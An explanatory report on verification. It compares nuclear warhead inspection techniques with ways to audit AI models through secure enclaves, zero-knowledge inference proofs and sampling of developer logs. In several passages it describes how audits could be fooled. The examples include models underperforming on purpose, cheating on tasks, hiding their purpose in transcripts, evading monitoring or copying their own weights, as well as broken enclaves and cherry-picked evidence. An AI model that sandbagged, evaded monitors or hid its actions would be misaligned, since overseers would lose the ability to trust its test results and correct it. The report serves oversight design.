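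A template can also distinguish one type of warhead from another, which an attribute check can't. Yan and Glaser report that most researchers consider templates harder to cheat. But the method requires a genuine warhead to start with. The usual proposal is for inspectors to pick one at random from deployed missiles, since a country would be unwise to arm those with dummies.

### Proving a match without recording the secret

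Both kinds of system still collect secret data, and both sides have to trust the electronics to handle it properly. Three researchers at Princeton and Microsoft tried to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain their protocol with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob checks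 that the two totals are equal. If her bags differ and she has rigged one pair of buckets to compensate, Bob has only a one in ten chance of leaving that pair uncounted.

The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the item, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. Thick or dense parts stop more of them, so the counts alone would form a picture of the weapon. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a preload, a starting count chosen so that a genuine item will bring the total to what the detector would record with no preload and nothing in the beam. Both sides know that total in advance.

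The method appeared in *Nature* in 2014. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes a design that uses tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay, so the host can create the preload by exposing the tubes to neutrons before the inspection. The tubes contain no electronics to tamper with.

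For example, the host and inspector might agree on a total of 1,000 counts at one detector position. The reference warhead would give 300 counts there, so the host preloads the detector with 700. A matching item brings the total to about 1,000, which the inspector already expected, so the inspector learns nothing about the 300.

Now suppose the host has substituted a dummy that lets more neutrons through and gives 360. The total is then about 1,060 instead of 1,000. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, here about 32, so the total is roughly 1.9 standard deviations too high. A genuine item would score that high about 3 per cent of the time, so this result alone doesn't prove cheating. But if ten positions are each 60 too high, their sum is 600 above the expected 10,000. That is six times the sum's standard deviation of 100, and chance is no longer a plausible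 explanation.

A dummy may give readings that are too high at some detectors and too low at others, so it is better to square the differences before combining them, so that they don't cancel out. Glaser and colleagues simulated a test object with tungsten rings replaced by lead. They set the test to reject 5 per cent of genuine items, which inspectors would then retest. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the lead less than 1 per cent of the time.

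### Why the preload must be random

Preloading exactly 700 every time would reveal the secret through the scatter in the totals. The average total would still be 1,000, but all the randomness would come from the 300 neutrons that passed through the warhead, so the standard deviation would be about 17 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough totals could recover the 300 by squaring the standard deviation.

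The host therefore draws each preload at random, with an average of 700 and the same scatter as natural counts of that size. The total then averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 32, however the counts divide between preload and warhead, so the inspector could have generated the same numbers without measuring the warhead.

The host could try to cheat by preparing a special preload of 640 for the dummy, since 640 + 360 is also 1,000. To prevent this, the host has to offer detectors in pairs, and the inspector decides which goes behind the reference and which behind the item under test. Half the time the inspector will put the special detector behind the reference, where it will read about 940, while the ordinary one behind the dummy will read about 1,060.

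*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives the odds that a cheating host escapes detection when the group of items is larger. Suppose nine of ten items are dummies with special preloads, and the test misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The host escapes if the inspector happens to pair everything as the host hoped, which has a one in ten chance, or if the inspector pairs them differently but the test misses the mismatch. The total chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent. A second round with fresh random choices would reduce it to under 4 per cent.

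### Empty containers and failed tests

A group at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, reviewed the proposal and objected that matching items could all be identical empty containers, however many times the test is repeated. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues saw no alternative to a reference warhead whose authenticity inspectors had established by other means. This method requires the warhead itself, not just a recording of it, at every inspection, and somebody has to guard it between inspections.

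They also pointed out that the secret is safe only when the test succeeds. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the preloads, which form a negative image of the warhead. If the item were slightly misaligned, its edges would appear in the counts. Even a misalignment too small to notice in one test could reveal a picture over many tests. The risk of exposure discourages a host from cheating, but an honest host could also lose the secret through an accident.

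The Sandia group did like that the inspector chooses the detectors at the last minute, and thought this could be useful with other kinds of instrument. After a successful test, the host can also hand over the detectors for checking, because they no longer contain anything secret.

### What happened in the laboratory

The early results came from computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at Princeton. It had a row of seven bubble detectors and used five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They added up the bubble counts from ten exposures of about four minutes each, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The table gives the probability that a genuine item would differ from the expected totals by at least as much as each test item did.

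| Item under test | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The genuine item looked entirely ordinary, and all but one of the dummies were obvious. A test that rejects anything below 0.05 would have caught the remaining dummy, but a limit of 0.01 would have let it through. More bubbles or more tests would help. The experiment also had more noise than the ideal method, partly because the host's picture of the reference was imprecise. That extra noise depends on the reference and could leak information over many inspections, though the host can reduce it by measuring the reference for longer.

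Another approach hides the item behind a sheet of material whose thickness only the host knows. In Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the neutron signal depends only on the combined thickness of the plutonium and the sheet. If the total is equivalent to 10 mm, the inspector can't tell 7 mm of plutonium behind a 3 mm sheet from 4 mm behind a 6 mm sheet, but does learn that the plutonium is no thicker than 10 mm.

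In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) combined such a sheet with a barrier made of about 500 simple electrical parts and no software. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and neutrons of different energies reach the detector at different times. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive in two short periods, one when uranium-235 should have absorbed many of them and one when it should not have, and discards the rest. The ratio between the two counting rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was six times the combined uncertainty.

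The result is strong, but the test was easy because the two samples were near opposite extremes of enrichment. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium, or a dummy with the right material in the wrong shape. They also note that no state has tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

Even an instrument that gives one number at a time can reveal a design if inspectors use it often enough. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated X-ray measurements of spheres with up to three layers. They could reconstruct the layers approximately from 1,030 single numbers with 1 per cent noise. They assumed a round object with a known centre and left out the secret sheet that a real system would use, so the result doesn't show that such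 a system would leak.

Yes-or-no answers add up in the same way. An inspector who could move the mass threshold might ask whether a container held more than 4 kg, then more than 2 or 6 kg depending on the answer, and so on. With a perfect instrument, ten answers would locate any mass between 0 and 8 kg to within 8 grams. The parties therefore have to fix both the questions and how many can be asked.

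### An agreed attribute or a trusted reference

An AI evaluator could also receive a verdict without the underlying data, and zero-knowledge proofs already exist for some calculations by AI models. But the parties would still need to agree on an attribute to test or have a trusted reference to compare with.

Under one possible treaty rule that Baker describes, developers must stop training a model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective benchmark. This attribute has the same form as "more than 2 kg of plutonium", but it is much easier to fake. A dummy warhead that passes the plutonium test has to contain over 2 kg of real weapon-grade plutonium, which is expensive to give up, but a model that passes a test for the absence of a dangerous ability may have underperformed on purpose, without anyone giving up anything. For some claims, such as that a model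 isn't scheming, evaluators don't yet have an agreed measurement to put behind the barrier.

A trusted reference would be a version of the model that evaluators had already tested thoroughly. AI has an advantage here because two copies of a file are either identical or not, with no noise to average out. But if the developer changes even one weight, the copies no longer match, and the evaluator can't tell from the mismatch whether the change made the model more dangerous.

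The problem with the Sandia group's empty containers also arises here, since a thousand copies of a badly tested model would all match. Evaluators also need to know that the reference is the model the company actually uses. For a public model, they could sample from the service that customers use, much as inspectors would take a warhead from a missile on duty. They would need access to the company's own systems to do the same for a model used only internally.

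## Testing a model inside secure hardware or with cryptographic proofs

A developer that refuses to hand over its weights can still let an outsider test them. One way is to lock the weights and the test inside a protected part of a processor that releases only the score. The other is for the developer to run the model on its own computers and prove mathematically which weights it used.

### How an enclave runs a test

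A secure enclave encrypts its memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the machine's administrators. It can also provide evidence of which program it is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts inside the enclave, the chip computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with that key. Anyone who checks the signature can confirm remotely which program is running.

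Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a procedure for safety tests. An auditor first agrees the questions and the scoring code with a regulator. Then, slightly simplified:

1. The enclave starts a published program, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and attests to the program and the public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the questions and scoring code.
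3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a compartment that stops the model or the scoring code from interfering with the rest of the program.
4. The code produces one overall score. The chip signs a statement that links this score to the hashes of the weights, questions and code, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. It also can't secretly rerun the test until the score improves, because the auditor encrypts the questions for one enclave, and a new enclave has a different key and can't decrypt them.

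The developer doesn't see the scoring code either, and has to trust that the regulator has read it properly. Malicious code could hide part of the weights in the score. But a test with 500 right-or-wrong questions has only 501 possible scores, so each score can carry about nine bits of information. Leaking a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 3.6 billion such tests, even if each parameter were stored in only four bits. A single score could still reveal a short fact, such as the model's number of layers.

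### The cost of the Cambridge prototype

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compressed it to four bits per parameter to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, then compared the results with those from the same compressed model outside the enclave and from an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

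| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without the enclave. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, because the enclave itself only about doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues think a finished system on GPUs with built-in protection, such as Nvidia's H100, could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 they described such protection as limited to one GPU, which is too small for the largest models. Nvidia has since announced hardware that extends it across a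 whole rack of chips.

An accuracy score alone can hide problems with the scoring. The scoring code couldn't read about one in ten of the compressed model's answers to the knowledge questions. The model's accuracy is 51.4 per cent if these answers count as wrong and 57.4 per cent if they are left out. An auditor who receives only a single number from a sealed enclave won't know about the unreadable answers unless the code was written to count them separately.

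The score also applies only to the compressed model. In an optional step, an enclave compresses the full model and attests that the small version came from it, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. In this test, they gave almost the same number of toxic answers, 12 and 13 out of 500, but differed more on knowledge.

In 2023, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, had already described a way to audit a model in an enclave, though Schnabl and colleagues considered it less general and harder to reproduce. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles some AI requests from its phones, so the basic technique works at scale. But Apple uses it to reassure customers about their data, whereas an audit has to work between two parties who may each want to cheat.

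### When the developer owns the machine

Enclaves work best for a customer who rents a computer from a reputable cloud company. An attacker would have to bring tools into the building to tamper with the hardware, and the cloud company has a strong interest in preventing that. In an audit, the developer being checked may own the building, which would give it the physical access needed to tamper with the hardware.

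Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves under these conditions. Some made the processor treat one part of its memory as another. In October 2025 a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere described a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a processor and its memory. They used it to recover keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise that their enclaves will withstand physical attacks of this kind.

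A dishonest developer who could read the enclave's memory would get the test questions. Worse, one who stole a signing key could invent a score and sign it without running the test, and the auditor would receive a valid attestation. If the machine were in the auditor's office instead, the weights would be at risk.

A cloud company could host the test, but it may not be neutral. Amazon designed the Nitro hardware and runs the buildings that house it, which makes it hard for a developer to tamper with. But Amazon also builds its own AI models and has invested in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that a forger would have to break all of it. However, this would put the weights in several enclaves, and breaking any one of them would leak the weights.

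Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked at the harder case of rival governments. They thought that security features built into AI chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but saw severe problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. They also suggested a small cluster of computers that both sides physically secure. This resembles the joint seals on the IAEA's equipment, and is probably the best remedy for an audit too. The seals would have to go on before the developer had been alone with the machine, because a key stolen before sealing could still be used to sign scores afterward.

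### How a proof replaces the special chip

With a cryptographic proof, the evaluator doesn't have to trust any hardware in the developer's building. The procedure in *NanoZK* (2026) is typical:

1. **Commitment.** The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. **Computation.** The evaluator sends a question, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer.
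3. **Proof.** The developer produces a file showing that the committed weights turn this question into this answer.
4. **Checking.** The evaluator runs a program that accepts or rejects the file.

The first step is useful even without the others. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers give an independent body a commitment, or cryptographic fingerprint, for every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and its training data. In a later dispute, a developer couldn't alter a checkpoint and pass it off as the original. It could still delete the original, which nobody could recover from the fingerprint.

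It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge computation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking that. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 50].

To check a developer's claim that matrix A times matrix B equals matrix C, the checker picks two random numbers, such as 3 and 10, and multiplies B by that pair, which gives 75 and 101. Multiplying A by 75 and 101 gives 277 and 629. Multiplying C by the original pair also gives 277 and 629, so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the bottom-right entry of C from 50 to 51, the last number would have been 639. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. A false claim passes only if the random numbers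 cancel the error, which is very unlikely when the checker draws them from a large enough range.

An evaluator can't use the shortcut directly, because the matrices contain the secret weights. Zero-knowledge proofs instead express the calculation as polynomials. The developer commits to these polynomials and answers random questions about them, adding random masks so that the answers reveal only whether the calculation was done correctly. The questions can be generated from a hash of the developer's earlier messages, so the developer can write the whole exchange into one file without the evaluator present. *NanoZK* calculates the chance that a false claim passes as about 3 in 10³⁷.

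A zero-knowledge proof protects only the developer's secrets. The developer runs the model, so it sees the evaluator's questions, as *NanoZK* acknowledges for its own method. An evaluator with secret questions about pathogens, for example, would have to reveal each one it used in a test.

The proof also may not hide everything the developer wants to keep secret. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor learns one value, calculated from the model's performance on an agreed set of texts, and nothing about the weights or the training data. But the architecture is public, because the auditor needs it to check the proof. Anthropic would presumably object, since it withholds its architecture even from the METR team in Anthropic's offices.

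Until recently, the main objection to cryptographic proofs was that they were too slow. According to Schnabl and colleagues, a method that South and colleagues proposed in 2024 for proving evaluation results was orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token on one core for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

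### FlashProve

Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to show that a reply came from a particular model and not a substitute. The team included researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. FlashProve's work grows with the 17 billion and not the 400 billion. It also feeds the weights to the GPU in pieces, so one H100 is enough, though the computer around it needs about 290 gigabytes of memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in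 *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, report these measurements:

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, which covers some 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
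| GPU time, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), only one earlier system had proved Maverick's output, and it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single request of that length, and much less per request when requests are batched.

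A company that wanted to prove every reply to its customers would need roughly 70 extra GPUs for each one it uses now. Proving the results of an evaluation takes far less computing. One H100 could prove 10,000 test answers, at 1,024 tokens per request, in about 26 hours. The proofs would fill 188 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer could check them one after another in two days. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a company to refuse tests of this kind.

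The limit on length is more serious. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or around 750 English words. That is enough for multiple-choice questions and many short questions on dangerous subjects, but far too little for the software tasks METR uses, in which a model may spend hours reading files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes.

Raising the limit will also increase the computation needed per token. *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, points out that at 1,024 tokens little of FlashProve's computation goes to attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as much. According to noze, the start-up Attestable announced a limit of 16,000 tokens in August 2026 but labelled its measurements alpha results.

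FlashProve's designers wrote computer-checked proofs of its main security guarantees in the language Lean, partly because Claude, whose choices can be hard to audit, had helped build the system. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean as a reference for the fast one, and the two agreed on every test. Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code might still not match exactly, so people have to compare them by hand.

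The program that creates the proofs has no such formal checks. A bug there couldn't make a correct checker accept a false claim, but it could put information about the weights into a proof, so the developer bears most of the risk.

Anthropic called the release intermediate progress. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory had plans to deploy the system, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers have some reason of their own to want the system, because it could reveal that an insider or intruder had tampered with a model in use.

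### Proving a slightly different model

The model in the proof differs slightly from the one customers normally use. GPUs run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which the GPU adds them. Proof systems work better with whole numbers. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve and its predecessors therefore prove the computation of a whole-number version of the served model.

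The two versions usually agree, but when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In that case, an honest company couldn't prove the answer it had given. This matters less in an evaluation, because the developer can use the stand-in to answer the questions from the start. The evaluator would then have evidence about the stand-in, just as the Cambridge prototype gave evidence about a compressed Llama.

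*Sable* avoids the mismatch by fixing every rounding step exactly, but it does not yet hide the weights, so it is unsuitable for a developer with a secret model. Song leaves the normal service unchanged and checks random samples of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. If at least half of the work is wrong, each sample has at least an even chance of hitting a wrong part, so the probability that 105 samples all miss is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be that low because a cheat could prepare many proofs in private and submit one that happened to pass, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts.

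With the default settings, this system makes 315 checks in three groups of 105, and a provider could still replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without being caught. That may be tolerable if the concern is a company substituting a cheaper model to save money. It is far too lax for a safety test, since changing a few words can turn dangerous instructions into harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the tokens requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the work. So far, Song has produced complete proofs mainly for small models. The proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. The argument that the fastest version protects secrets is unfinished.

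A developer could also exploit randomness in the model's answers. Language models often choose each token partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer half the time. A developer who controlled the random numbers could generate 20 answers and send a harmless one, since the chance that all 20 were dangerous is only about one in a million. The proof would be valid because the committed weights did produce that answer. Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next does not prevent a similar trick. The evaluator could prevent this by supplying the random numbers, provided the proof covers how the model uses them.

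### What each method proves

An enclave's attestation shows that a program ran a test on a set of weights and got a certain score, and that all three match known fingerprints, provided the chip is genuine and nobody has broken it. A valid zero-knowledge proof shows that whoever made it had weights matching the commitment, and that those weights can produce the answer from the question, provided standard cryptographic assumptions hold and the checking program is correct. Neither method by itself shows that customers get the same model.

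Neither method shows that a model's answer is safe. A proof is just as valid when the answer gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The methods also don't show whether the test was any good. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties. Even if inspectors confirmed beyond doubt that a model scores below an agreed level on a test of dangerous abilities, someone would still have to work out whether that level keeps people safe.

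| | Secure enclave | Cryptographic proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the evaluator must trust | The chip's maker, and everyone who has had physical access to the machine | The mathematics and the checking program |
| Whether the developer sees the questions | No, unless it breaks the enclave | Yes |
| What the evaluator receives | An agreed score | Usually the answers, with a proof of each |
| Extra cost | About 2 times on the same kind of processor, and 48 times compared with a GPU, in the 2025 prototype | 70 to 95 times the GPU time with FlashProve |
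| Model tested | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active |
| Kinds of test | In principle, any program that fits | Short questions and answers, for now |

The enclave is more flexible than a proof system because it can run almost any program. An evaluator could submit code that examines the model's internal states or trains it a little further, and receive only the result. This would provide some of the deeper access that Casper and colleagues want, without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. A proof system can in principle cover such calculations too, but somebody has to design and check a proof for each new kind of calculation.

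A cryptographic proof is the better choice for a fixed set of short questions that the developer may see, because a valid proof is convincing even if the developer owns every machine involved. If the questions must stay secret, only an enclave works of the two methods, and the evaluator should be very careful about who guards it.

### Tests that depend on people

Both methods suit tests written in advance, but much of the most useful probing is improvised. A tester notices an odd phrase in a reply, follows it up and ends up examining behavior nobody had planned to examine.

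A tester can converse with a model running inside an enclave, but the model's replies then leave the enclave and can reveal more than a single score would. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that someone might learn part of a model by questioning it, which their design does not prevent. Their prototype would also take about six minutes to produce a 500-word reply.

With a cryptographic proof, the tester can read each reply immediately and receive the proof later. But a long conversation soon exceeds 1,024 tokens. When the model uses outside tools, the tester also needs other evidence that the tools returned what the developer says they did.

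A sealed test can also miss cheating by the model. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. An enclave programmed to return only a time horizon would have reported one correctly signed number, with no indication that the model had cheated.

Human evaluators could first explore the model through ordinary remote access, under a confidentiality agreement, and turn the failures they found into a fixed test. An enclave or a proof system would then run that test on later versions, when the developer might be less willing to give people access. The test would gradually go out of date as the models changed, so evaluators would need to explore the newer versions from time to time.

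## Making sure that limited evidence is genuine

A developer that decides which records an evaluator may read can mislead the evaluator without forging anything. Suppose a company has run 20 internal tests of a model's honesty, 14 with reassuring results and six with worrying ones. If it hands over only ten of the reassuring reports, every page is authentic, but the evaluator still reaches the wrong conclusion. A plant operator who plans the inspectors' route has a similar opportunity. Every limit on what a verifier sees makes deception easier, because whoever controls the evidence shown can select or alter it.

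### Who handles the instrument last

The problem is worst when the evidence is a single green or red light. According to *Information barriers and authentication*, an information barrier must not release secrets to the inspector, and the inspector must be convinced that the light accurately reflects what is in the container. Arms control specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

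Either check is fairly easy by itself. A host that builds the instrument and guards it until the inspection can be confident that it leaks nothing, but the inspector has little reason to trust what the light shows. If the inspector builds it, the host has to worry about a hidden transmitter. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the resulting dispute, in which each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument before use, though only one can be.

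Testing the instrument on known samples can't rule out tampering. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns of a "hidden switch" that makes equipment work properly during tests but give altered results in real use. For example, the program might always show green if the operator held down the power button for four seconds. To find such a switch, the inspector may have to take the instrument apart, but the host won't allow that once the instrument has measured a secret object.

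MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host and the inspector design the instrument together and make several identical copies. The host certifies all of them. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and another to take home and dismantle, and the spares go into storage under a joint seal.

Suppose there are ten copies and the host has rigged five. The cheating succeeds if the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles a clean one, which has a probability of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. No other number of rigged copies gives the host a better chance. If the inspector dismantles three copies instead of one, the host's best chance falls to 13 per cent.

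These odds hold only if nobody tampers with the copies between the choice and the inspection, so somebody has to guard them all. MacArthur and colleagues admit that this can be cumbersome and expensive. Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which the parties buy parts and software anonymously so that a saboteur doesn't know which ones to alter.

An AI evaluator could use the same method for an enclave test, running the test on one machine and sending another to a laboratory. That would catch a machine the developer had modified, but not a flaw that every chip of that model shares. Such flaws are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies, and note that manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production.

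### What seals and signatures leave out

Seals and digital signatures help protect evidence when no inspector is present, but neither is enough to show that the evidence is genuine. Under the IAEA's glossary, inspectors must examine the seal, how it is attached and the container itself, because someone could open the back of a box without breaking its seal. A camera's signed picture can be unaltered and still show a staged scene. The IAEA's equipment can also send regular reports on its own condition, so staff learn of a failure or tampering before the next visit.

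A signed log from an AI developer has the same limitation as the picture. The signature can show which computer wrote an entry, but not whether the program on that computer recorded everything it should have.

### How many items an inspector has to check

Inspectors can't measure every item in a large store, so they choose some at random. If a store held 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a thief who emptied whole cans would have to empty at least eight to get 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

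If inspectors check n of N cans, each empty can has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping their attention. The chance that all d empty cans escape is therefore about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to β, the chance of failure that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 1,000, d = 8 and β = 0.1, the eighth root of 0.1 is about 0.75. The sample is therefore about 1,000 × 0.25, or just over 250 cans, which the IAEA rounds up to 251. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 250. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the approximation is at most three items too high in all cases relevant to safeguards.

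The IAEA doesn't always aim for 90 per cent. Its glossary lists three common levels, which give these samples for the same store:

| Level | Intended chance of catching the theft | Cans to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 28 |
| Medium | 50% | 83 |
| High | 90% | 251 |

Random sampling also limits what inspectors learn. At the high level, they learn nothing about the contents of 749 cans, yet the owner can't safely falsify any of them without knowing which ones the inspectors will pick. Inspectors can check a smaller share of the items when a thief would have to falsify more of them. In a technical manual, the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers of 20 kg of uranium each. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, or 75 whole containers, inspectors need to check only 470 containers, under 4 per cent of the total.

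A thief might instead take a little uranium from many containers. Removing a fifth from each would mean tampering with 375 of them, but a quick radiation check could miss so small a change. Inspectors therefore also make precise measurements, and 96 are enough because so many containers would be affected. In each of the manual's three examples of dividing the theft among seven groups of items around the plant, the thief's chance of escaping detection stays below 5 per cent.

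### Sampling an AI developer's logs

The same formula works for a developer's logs, up to a point. Suppose a company says it has reported every session in which one of its AI agents tried to evade monitoring. If the company has left 100 or more such sessions (d = 100) out of its report, and the log holds a million sessions, an evaluator who wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting the omission has to read about 22,800 sessions chosen at random, or 2.3 per cent. The other 97.7 per cent, including most of the company's research plans, can remain private.

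However, there is no accepted value of d for AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a threshold because a bomb needs a certain amount of material, whereas even one session in which a model copied its own weights to an outside server would be serious. With d = 1, the formula requires a sample of 900,000 sessions, so sampling saves almost no work. Sampling is therefore much better for checking how often something happens than for showing that it has never happened.

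The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified item whenever they check one. This is reasonable for an empty can but less so for a transcript, in which an agent may have hidden its purpose. If inspectors spot only half of the bad sessions in the sample, the chance of missing all 100 rises from 10 to about 32 per cent.

Another assumption is that all items are the same size. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when sizes vary and a thief empties as few containers as possible. The thief would choose the fullest ones, so d, the number of containers emptied, would be smaller than the average size suggests. AI sessions vary in size far more than cans of plutonium do, from a two-line question to a week's work by a team of agents. An evaluator could sort them by length and sample the long ones more heavily.

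Inspectors could also sample training records. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating parts of the declared training on a separate set of trusted chips to see whether the results match. If a developer had misreported at least 50 of 1,000 segments, repeating 46 would give a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. Repeating that many would add nearly 5 per cent to the cost of training, a large sum for a leading model. It also isn't yet clear how to catch a developer that designs its code and data to pass such partial checks.

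### Entries that were never written

A random sample can't include an entry that isn't in the log. One precaution against deletion is to number the entries and include in each one a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. Removing an entry then makes the fingerprints inconsistent, which the evaluator can detect if they already hold a later fingerprint. This method can't detect events that the developer never recorded.

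Baker and colleagues outline a more ambitious system, in which AI chips sign a certificate for every job, stating which model, data and code the job used. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, might also prevent the owner from deleting a certificate or failing to make one. A limited version of the certificates exists, but the comprehensive version is only an outline.

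A cruder method resembles the nuclear material balance. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the logs account for 6.6 million, the chips spent the other 600,000 hours idle, under repair or doing something undeclared, and power meters could help show which. This method might reveal a secret training run, but not a missing safety test that took 200 chip-hours, because the uncertainty in the total is far larger than that.

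Evaluators with access to a company's systems could also check whether its log of monitoring alarms is complete by setting off some alarms themselves. If the company drops one alarm in ten and an evaluator sets off 30 on undisclosed days, the chance that all 30 appear in the log is about 4 per cent. The test works only if the company cannot tell the planted alarms from real ones. Otherwise it could log every planted alarm and still drop real ones.

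Documents are harder to check because no meter records how many should exist. An evaluator can choose documents from an index instead of accepting a folder the company has assembled, and can look for references to reports it wasn't given. Employees may also know of missing reports. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their methods and consider these the most ready for use, though they find their effectiveness unclear. METR's team in Anthropic's offices has an advantage because someone there may mention a report that isn't in any index.

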